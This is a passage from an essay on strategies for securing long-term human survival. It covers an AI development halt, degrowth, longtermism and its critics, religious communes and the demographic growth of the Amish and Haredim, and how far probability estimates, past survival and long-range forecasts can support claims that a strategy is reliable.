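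Others want to halt the development of advanced AI until its developers can show that it is safe. In principle, people could restart the work later. But a halt would also delay any help AI could give against other dangers. Ord's 2020 estimates for the next hundred years put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from everything else at roughly 1 in 15. If safe AI would have removed half of those other risks, a century's delay would lower the chance of survival by about three percentage points. The halt would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 7%. That might be easy if researchers used the time well, but a halt that only postponed the same danger would make things worse.

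Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to produce less and use less energy and fewer materials. This fits Jonas's concern that rising consumption and population could gradually ruin the conditions for human life. Degrowth could reduce pollution and pressure on ecosystems, but it would do little about engineered viruses or hostile AI unless it also limited the relevant research. A poorer society might also have less to spend on vaccines and other defences, though it could choose to prioritise them.

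Any of these can be an ordinary policy or a committed strategy, depending on whether its supporters would ever change course. An accelerationist could say in advance which test results would justify stopping, and a campaigner for a halt could say what evidence of safety would justify ending it. Supporters of degrowth could name a level of environmental damage at which growth would be acceptable again. People who can't imagine any such evidence have adopted an ideology, even if their present policy happens to be right.

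### Longtermism and the "techno-utopian approach"

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) describes how it has become one of the main ideas of effective altruism. In a passage quoted in a blog post about it, the article calls longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" that could give people an excuse to dismiss atrocities.

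By one low estimate, 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, more than are alive today. Someone who relied on that calculation alone could justify almost any crime. Longtermists can reply that they also accept moral rules against such crimes, and that MacAskill's warnings about lock-in are meant to keep later generations free to disagree with him.

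Cremer and Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, make a broader criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021, revised 2024). They argue that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. They say it combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which in some situations requires people to choose whatever is best for the far future.

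Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. They point out that under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Giving up dangerous technologies then looks like a disaster in itself, and the remaining option is to develop them under heavy surveillance.

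Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. Like Hobson and Corry, they fear that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of a sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but governments that adopt such powers may differ in other ways that also raise the death toll.

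They argue that people can give up dangerous technologies, citing a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging, but weather weapons were probably easier for states to give up than advanced AI would be, because AI promises far greater military and commercial advantages.

There are several good replies to their critique. Almost every moral view counts extinction as terrible, so nobody has to be a transhumanist or a utilitarian to work on preventing it. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, and want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. They also admit that the "approach" they criticize is an ideal type, and that individual writers differ from it. Not everyone in the field assumes that technology is unstoppable. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, now want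 a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

The charge of response risk is harder to answer, because it applies to anyone who recommends drastic measures, whatever their moral beliefs. Cremer and Kemp propose that ordinary citizens deliberate about such measures and approve them first. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions than small groups of experts, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that could get many of them killed.

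Letting voters refuse policies would probably prevent some of the worst abuses, but voters have less reason to refuse a policy that benefits them and endangers only people born centuries later. This problem led Jonas to consider tyranny. A citizens' assembly could appoint some of its members to speak for future generations, although they would have to guess what those generations would want.

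## Can a religion secure survival?

Human survival may require commitment over many generations, which religions have sustained for longer than almost any political movement. Judaism, Buddhism, Christianity and Islam have each lasted well over a thousand years, through plagues, conquests and the fall of states that supported them, while the Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74. A religion might protect humanity because its teachings about God are true. It might also help, whether or not they are true, by giving people rules that hold their communities together.

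### Promises that humanity will last

In the book of Genesis, God promises Noah that no flood will ever destroy the earth again. The Qur'an teaches that God created the heavens and the earth for an appointed term, and that only God knows when it will end. Some believers take such passages to mean that humanity can't die out before the time God has set. If they are right, humanity has a guarantee of survival until then that no space settlement, world government or AI could give.

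Even so, the guarantee wouldn't make religious commitment a useful strategy. Faith makes people no safer if God will preserve humanity whatever they do, and if God will preserve them only while they obey, their survival is no more certain than their obedience. Rabbi Chaim of Volozhin (1749–1821) held an extreme form of the conditional view, teaching that the universe would return to nothing if Torah study stopped everywhere for even a moment. Students at his academy, in what is now Belarus, studied in shifts around the clock.

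People sometimes read more into these promises than the texts contain. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres recalls a 2009 hearing at which the American congressman John Shimkus cited the promise to Noah as a reason not to worry about global warming. But rising seas could drown many cities without destroying the earth, and the promise doesn't mention nuclear war.

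Many religious thinkers who believed firmly in providence still expected people to look after themselves. John Calvin, who taught that God fixes the length of every life, wrote in the *Institutes of the Christian Religion* that God has also put people in charge of preserving their lives and given them the foresight to notice dangers. Around 639, the caliph Umar turned back from Syria because of a plague. When one of his commanders asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree, Umar replied that he was fleeing from one decree of God to another. On this view, a vaccine or an asteroid telescope may be the means by which God keeps a promise to preserve humanity. Believers would then still have to take precautions, without any special knowledge of which ones will work.

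The theologian Gordon Kaufman thought the nuclear age called for a change in doctrine. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985) he argued that people could now end human history by themselves, and that trusting God to step in would weaken their sense of responsibility for preventing it.

### An end and a new beginning

Other teachings expect the present world to end and a better one to follow. This belief could make people passive, but the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann argued in *Theology of Hope* (1964) that Christians who expect God to make the world new will refuse to put up with it as it is.

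In the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, an early Buddhist text, how long people live depends on how they behave. As they steal, lie and kill, human lifespans shorten to ten years. For seven days people mistake one another for wild animals and kill each other, but a few hide in forests and mountains and live on roots and fruit. When the survivors come out, they agree to stop killing, and lifespans grow longer again. Their hiding places work rather like Jebari's refuges, but the survivors rebuild by reforming their conduct instead of using tools and manuals.

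Torres claims that human extinction is impossible from a religious point of view, because souls outlive bodies and Christianity and Islam promise a remade world after this one. On this view, a believer has no extinction to study. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, makes a similar point by distinguishing apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, from extinction, which ends that order and leaves nobody in the universe to care.

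Torres is right that the two ideas differ, but wrong that belief in an afterlife removes the concern. Most Christians and Muslims believe in an afterlife and still go to the doctor, and both religions treat murder as a grave sin. A war that killed eight billion people would be murder on the largest possible scale. In a 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, the US Catholic bishops wrote that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power to come close to destroying God's creation.

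The argument works better against people who expect the end very soon. Torres cites surveys in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return within a few decades, and 83% of people in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to appear in their lifetimes. Someone who expects the world to end by 2050 has little reason to pay for a sea wall built to last until 2150. In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support government action on climate change. But many people who tell pollsters the end is near also save for retirement, so it is hard to predict from the surveys alone what they would do.

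### Teilhard's rise of mind

The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) thought evolution revealed humanity's destiny. According to Moynihan, he came to believe that all of cosmic history was a rise towards more complex forms of intelligence, and that not even the death of the stars would stop it. He also believed that technology was joining human minds into a kind of planetary brain.

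In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), Teilhard called the end of this process the Omega Point. He admitted that a collision with another body in space or some other disaster could in theory wipe everyone out first, but thought there were higher reasons for being sure that it wouldn't. Humans were irreplaceable, so they had to reach the goal. This argument is weak, because humanity's importance doesn't affect whether a comet hits Earth. Although Teilhard considered the goal certain, he still wanted people to work towards it, because he worried that humanity might lose its appetite for progress and go on strike.

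Even if Teilhard was right, human beings might not survive. Moynihan quotes him as writing that the triumph of intelligence requires the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Teilhard compared the beings that would replace humanity to a tumour that pushes it aside. Christians had disagreed about this long before him. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly, while some medieval mystics looked forward to an end in which everything human would disappear.

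### Why some religious communes lasted

A religion could also help people survive by entirely natural means. American communes are a good test case because people founded many of them and most soon broke up.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected data on the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century communes to test the costly signalling theory of religion. A commune fails if too many members eat the food without doing the work. According to the theory, rules against alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders put off people who only want an easy life, so the remaining members can trust one another more.

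The religious communes demanded more than twice as many sacrifices of their members as the secular ones did, and the more they demanded, the longer they tended to last. In secular communes, demanding more made no clear difference. This may be because, as the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argue, members of religious communes expect their main reward in the next life. A bad harvest can disappoint them without showing that their sacrifice was pointless.

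In an earlier study of 200 communes, Sosis found that secular communes were up to four times as likely as religious ones to dissolve in any given year. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, in which 63% of the religious ones but only 17% of the secular ones survived for ten years. If the risk of dissolving was the same every year, it was about 4.5% a year for religious communes and 16% for secular ones. This is a large advantage, but at 4.5% a year only about one religious commune in a hundred would last a century.

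The advantage may not even come from religion. Bader and colleagues point out that most earlier studies compared religious and secular communes without allowing for other differences. They used directories from 1995 and 2000 to follow 454 modern American communes, and controlled for differences such as size, leadership and how often members ate together. With these controls, religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, were older or owned their land.

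This is better evidence about what religion does by itself, but it covers only five years. The directories were also voluntary and left out some of the most durable religious communities, including traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Christian group that has practised common ownership since the sixteenth century. Religion could also work indirectly, for instance by persuading members to give their land to the community.

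### The Amish and the Haredim

Larger religious communities can last much longer, especially if they have many children and keep most of them in the faith. The Amish, Christians who limit their use of modern technology, began as a separate church in 1693. In June 2026 there were about 421,200 of them in North America, 32% more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as adults, so the average couple adds more than four adult members to the next generation.

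Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its own figures since 2017 imply about 22 years, and if the past year's growth continued, doubling would take 28. Growth was faster in the twentieth century. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, so the population doubled about every 16 years.

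The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing faster still. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, count about 1.45 million of them in Israel, up from 750,000 in 2009. At the current growth rate of 4.2% a year, their number would double in 17 years. They are also very young, making up 13.9% of Israel's population but only 10.5% of its eligible voters, according to official figures reported in The Yeshiva World's *Election Demographics* (2026).

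### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks that groups like these could outlast the rest of modern civilisation. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that natural selection keeps cultures well suited to their surroundings. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it as a result of war, famine or disease. Since then a single elite culture has spread across most of the world, and peace and wealth have removed most of the selection pressure on it. Its norms now change quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival, and very few rival cultures remain to replace it if those norms become harmful. Hanson calls this cultural drift and sees falling birth rates as its clearest sign.

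He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a response to his work, summarises the timescale as 50 to 100 years for innovation to stop, then hundreds of years before the descendants of groups such as the Amish and Haredim repopulate the earth. The arithmetic is right, assuming steady growth. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number eight billion in about 280 years, or in 400 years at last year's slower rate.

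Small changes in fertility or retention would make a huge difference over such a long time. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* objects that these groups have many children only because they keep women at home and poorly educated. The Haredim are a partial counterexample. Cahaner and Malach report that 81% of Haredi women now have jobs, and that 77% of Haredi girls take at least one school-leaving exam, up from 31% in 2008–2009. Haredi women still have 6.5 children on average, but that is down from 7.5 about two decades ago, so the objection may turn out to be partly right.

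These groups' growth also depends on the societies around them. Haredi families benefit from modern medicine, but only 54% of Haredi men work, and few serve in the army that defends them. *Haredim in Israel 2050* (Malach, Yakir and Portal, 2026) projects that the Haredim will make up 22–25% of Israel's population by 2050. It estimates that if their habits don't change, the country's economy will be about 10% smaller than if they worked and studied like other Jewish Israelis. A group that makes up 14% of a country can leave medicine and defence mostly to its neighbours. If it grew to 90%, its own members would have to do that work, and the group might change.

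Hanson's forecast also assumes that innovation needs a large human population. If transformative AI arrives around 2038, Ord's median date, machines could keep innovating as the population fell. Hanson thinks human-level AI might revive competition between cultures, if people let AI systems develop their own cultures.

### The Shakers and Aum Shinrikyo

Strict demands on members can also destroy a community. The Shakers, a Christian sect, came to America in 1774 and built 19 settlements in ten states, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Maine Atlas*. They gave up private property, marriage and sex. At their peak they numbered about 6,000, according to Michigan Public's *The Stewards Of A Disappearing Faith* (2016). Because they were celibate, every new member had to come from outside, and eventually hardly anyone came. Only two Shakers were left when Sister June Carpenter died on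 3 November 2026, according to Enking's *One of three remaining Shakers has died* (2026).

Anyone studying communes in 1900 would have considered today's last remaining Shaker village, founded in 1783, a great success. It had survived for over a century while requiring celibacy, which is about as demanding as a rule can be. The same rule may help keep a commune together for generations and still leave it with no one to carry it on.

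Aum Shinrikyo, which Shoko Asahara founded in Japan in the 1980s, also asked followers who lived in its communes to give up their families and property. Asahara taught that an apocalyptic war was coming, and that killing people could save them from bad karma. After failed attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

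The trust that helps a commune bring in its harvest also helped Aum run a secret weapons programme. Demanding sacrifices from members makes them loyal to whatever the group wants and makes it harder for doubters to leave. Aum was small and its weapons worked badly, but a similar group with an engineered virus could be far more dangerous. The movement survived the attack, and many of its followers regrouped under the name Aleph.

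### From a lasting group to a lasting species

The old religions that exist today are the ones that happened to survive, which makes religion look more durable than it is. If a thousand sects each had a 1% chance of dying out every year, about 49 would still exist after 300 years. Historians might look for what made those 49 last, even though they had been no safer than the others. Bader and colleagues' finding that older communes last longer has the same problem. Communes may grow stronger with age, or the fragile ones may have died out before reaching it.

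Like an ideology, a religion can last without making its followers any safer. The Amish have no defence against a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic that starts elsewhere.

The Amish might still be useful after a disaster that left some people alive. Many know how to farm without mains electricity, and their population is thousands of times larger than the 80 people Jebari considers enough to keep the species going. However, nearly 60% of them live in three American states. They are also pacifists and would struggle to protect their food from millions of hungry neighbours.

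If the whole world lived without advanced technology, most human-made dangers would disappear, but natural ones would remain, and nobody could deflect an asteroid, for example. Researchers have used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, a low-technology humanity would have about a 99% chance of surviving for 10,000 years and a 32% chance of surviving for a million. Since the rate is an upper bound, the true chances may be higher. These are good odds for bare survival over 10,000 years, but not for lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable.

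The estimate also assumes that people never return to dangerous technology, but Hanson expects that they would. Once the Amish or Haredim dominated the world, he thinks, they would become rich and peaceful, create a new world culture and begin to drift as well. In an October 2026 post, he warned that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to keep their cultures well adapted. If each rise carried a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe, humanity would have about a 40% chance of surviving five.

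## How far can a claim that a strategy is reliable be trusted?

Nobody can measure the reliability of a strategy for human survival by trying it on a thousand planets and counting how many still have people after ten thousand years. Anyone who calls a world government, an AI guardian or a way of life reliable has to argue from theory, from how long people have survived so far, or from forecasters' judgement. These are all useful, but they support much weaker claims than people often make.

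### Mistakes in the argument

Suppose a report concludes that a strategy has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of failure if the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the strategy failing and A for the argument being sound, the overall chance of failure is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

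Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the strategy would fail one time in ten if it did. The second half of the formula is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, while the first half is still about one in a billion. The total chance of failure is therefore about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so redesigning the strategy to bring the argument's estimate down to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

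The formula also applies to guarantees. A proof that a strategy can't fail sets P(X | A) to zero but doesn't change the second half of the formula.

The chance that an argument for a strategy's reliability contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the background theory, in the model of the particular problem, or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had a flawed model of how its lithium would behave. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999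 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric ones.

The physicists who assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had to consider whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the galaxy without destroying the stars. The argument takes about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

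Smaller probability estimates are even less believable. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in a talk at Oxford. The collider may well be that safe, but nobody can be sure enough of their own reasoning to justify such a low figure.

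When a risk estimate is moderate, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Ord and colleagues accept that their formula also applies to their own paper, but show that this matters little. In the example above, even a 90% chance that their whole approach is mistaken would leave the risk at about 1 in 100,000, still far above one in a billion. They also accept that people can know some tiny probabilities very well, such as the odds of winning a lottery, but a lottery is a simple mechanism that people have run many times.

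The best way to make a safety claim more trustworthy is to support it with several independent arguments. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that they would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If that was also wrong, either the black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million, but the real chance may be higher because the same physicists may make the same mistake in all three.

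Arguments about governments, ideologies and faiths are much shakier than arguments about particles. Suppose supporters of a world government calculate a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, but there is a 20% chance that their argument is flawed and that the real risk is 30% per century. On paper, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving ten centuries. The real figure is

0.8 × 0.999¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

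Even if the supporters improved their design until the calculated risk was one in a million, confidence in the strategy should still be about 80%, because that is how likely their argument is to be right.

### Why past survival is weak evidence

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a mistake in the analysis of strangelets. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody lives on the planets that have been destroyed. People on a lucky planet in a dangerous universe would see much the same evidence as people in a safe one. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, though their correction depends on a complicated model of when planets form.

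If intelligent life can evolve only after ten million years without a large asteroid impact, every intelligent species will find that its planet had ten million years without one, however often asteroids hit planets like its own. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this kind of bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of humanity's past to estimate limits on the yearly rate of natural extinction. If that rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the paper rules out any higher rate. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so rates above that are unlikely. Counting from the origin of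 the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

They then checked whether the anthropic shadow could make these limits too low. In their simplest model, a species becomes able to study its own past through a single lucky step. Suppose this step takes a million years on average, but species like ours die out after an average of a thousand. Almost all of them would die out before they could study their past. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually early, within about a thousand years, so their scientists would find a short history, whereas human scientists have found a long one. Even if the step is extremely unlikely, the strictest limit in this model rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

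This reasoning fails if science can't arise early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to arise, every species that had scientists would have survived at least that long, and we could learn nothing about the danger from the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because human cultures developed at very different speeds. Art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

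They also argue that anyone who explains humanity's survival by extreme luck should allow for the possibility of early science, which would need luck too. They say that if the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 1 in 200 million, but it is actually about 1 in 485 million. The error doesn't affect their argument, but it shows how easily a careful paper can include a wrong number.

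Extinction rates of other species are a useful check, because those extinctions would not have stopped humans from existing to count them. The highest cited estimate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. This is well below the limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone but slightly above the limit of 1 in 870,000, which suggests treating that limit with some caution.

None of this applies to new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk that year of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate consistent with the fossil record.

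The record of survival in the nuclear age is too short to rule out much extinction risk. The anthropic shadow isn't really a problem here, because there were already scientists when the nuclear age began, and on this model they can take the record since then at face value. But by the same one-in-ten standard, t years of survival make only yearly risks above 2.3/t unlikely. The 81 years since Hiroshima therefore count only against extinction risks above about 1 in 35 per year, which is higher than any serious estimate.

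### How well can anyone forecast over decades?

Forecasters can study causes as well as the record of survival, but there is very little evidence that they can predict far ahead accurately. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Even precise ones can be hard to check, because governments may stop collecting the relevant figures.

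*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest good test of forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists about events in the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants in both years estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. Those asked in 1997 also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

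Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average score over all periods | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
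| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the generalists, and they also beat a formula that was given in advance the rate at which countries would go nuclear. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The specialists on borders had no advantage.

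The study by Tetlock and colleagues is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which some sceptics had thought impossible. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. By extending the trend in accuracy, they estimated that forecasts about borders would be no better than a coin toss after just over 50 years.

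The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over five years becomes a 41% risk over 25. Most people who began with a forecast of 10% or more raised it for later periods by less than a constant rate would imply. The same habit would make a strategy for the next thousand years look much safer than it is.

A good score on a forecast of nuclear war can be weak evidence that the forecaster judged the risk correctly. In 1997 the specialists gave an 11% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had been used in the first ten years. Nobody knows whether their lower estimate was closer to the true risk. Even if that risk had been 5% per year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear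 use. The two groups' forecasts for the period up to 2097 hardly differed, at 40% for the specialists and 42% for the generalists.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 6% and 1% estimates of extinction risk by 2100, gave participants much more time to think. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They first worked alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes.

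Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of existential risk may be the best available, but a later check of 38 near-term questions doesn't justify much confidence in them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that both were much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that current trends would continue. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in green technology. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert had expected 0.6 million.

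Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming nothing changes, though not more accurate than assuming trends continue. But for extinction, a forecast that nothing changes would be right every year until extinction happened, and nobody would be left to record the error.

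### Cluelessness about the distant future

Even people who forecast particular events well might have no idea whether a strategy will do more good than harm in the long run. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we face this uncertainty about nearly everything we do. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives the example of a priest named Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. The rescue was good by any ordinary standard, but it had enormous later effects that he couldn't have foreseen.

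Most actions have effects like this, because small delays change which people meet and which children they conceive. Those children do things that other children would not have done, and the effects continue for as long as there are people. Lenman concluded that if the good or bad done in the distant future far outweighs what anyone can foresee, people have no idea which of their actions have the best consequences.

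Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that an action's distant effects don't fade, because the number of people affected grows over time, and that the good and bad effects don't cancel out, even if they are random. If an action had a million equally large effects, each as likely to be good as bad, the total good and total bad would typically differ by about 800 times the size of a single effect.

A better reply is that people should choose by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but there is no reason to think this more likely than if she were not helped. These possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value, and the choice depends on the immediate benefit. *The Cluelessness Objection* makes the same point about saving a child's life.

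Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be 1/2 if the options are red and not red, but much smaller if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves accepts that the principle can't be right in every case, but thinks it is clearly right for the old lady, since every story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping her.

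But an action's possible good and bad effects don't always cancel out. Greaves calls the problem "complex" when there are reasons to expect an action's distant effects to be better than the alternative's, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The example in *Cluelessness* is giving people bed nets to protect them from malaria, which saves children but also changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad. Committed strategies are even clearer examples. There are serious arguments that a world government might prevent a nuclear war or become a permanent tyranny, and that a settlement on Mars might preserve humanity or start a war with Earth.

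Mogensen thinks a single probability would understate how uncertain people are in such cases, so they should instead consider every probability that is reasonable given the evidence, and prefer one option to another only if it does better on all of them. Philosophers call this the maximality rule. Suppose a strategy would cut the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points this century, but reasonable people could expect its later effects to be anything from 5 points better to 5 points worse. Its total effect would be between a gain of 7 points and a loss of 3. The rule would allow people to either adopt or reject the strategy.

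This problem particularly affects efforts to improve the distant future, because nobody can observe whether they work and people have to rely on intuition. Mogensen doesn't insist that the maximality rule is correct, and is inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruists are right. But it is difficult to find a decision theory that supports those priorities without overstating what people know.

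There are several ways to resist this conclusion. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, meaning that people can still give a best guess but should expect to change it a lot as they learn more. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues instead that rationality doesn't require a precise guess, and that the right answer may sometimes be indeterminate. This disagreement matters less than it seems for someone choosing a committed strategy, because a guess that would change with the next good argument is a poor reason to bind people for a thousand years, even if it is a reasonable basis for a decision they can reverse next year.

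Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies that people who judge actions by their consequences should be no more troubled by ignorance of distant effects than people who believe in an external world are by scepticism about it. This may save the moral theory, but it doesn't help anyone choose a strategy, because the effects could matter a great deal even if people can't find out what they are.

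I think the most useful reply to Lenman is to ask a narrower question. He was concerned with every good and bad effect an action will ever have, while a claim that a strategy is reliable concerns only whether humanity survives. People can see that a self-sufficient refuge could outlast a pandemic without deciding whether a larger population would be good. But they still know little about how a world government would affect the risk of extinction in the year 3000.

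### What evidence could count

A few decades of success can't show that a strategy will work for centuries. By the one-in-ten standard, even 300 years of human survival under a world government would show only that the yearly risk was probably below about 1 in 130, which is still compatible with a risk of roughly 50% per century. It would take 230,000 years of survival to support a claim that the risk was as low as 0.1% per century.

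Smaller failures can provide evidence about a strategy's reliability long before a catastrophe would. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the model behind an estimate of a rare disaster also correctly predicts how often smaller ones happen. Suppose the designers of a system for controlling dangerous laboratories use a model that predicts an average of one escaped germ per decade and an extremely low chance of a fatal pandemic. If five or more germs escape in the first decade, either the model is wrong or something with a probability of about 0.4% has happened. A decade with no escapes would be less informative, since a system that stops ordinary accidents might still fail against a deliberate attack.

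Supporters and critics can also look for near-term events about which they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people with very different views about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. Tetlock and colleagues recommend something similar for disputes about forecasting. Both sides would state in advance their predictions and how much each result should change their views, so that neither could explain away an awkward result.

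Suppose supporters of a strategy give a 90% chance that some early sign of success will appear within 20 years, and critics give 30%. A neutral observer who starts out thinking that either side is equally likely to be right should become 75% confident in the supporters if the sign appears, and only 12.5% confident if it doesn't. A bold prediction that fails can lower confidence in a strategy more than a correct one would raise it, which is presumably one reason people rarely make such predictions about their own ideology.

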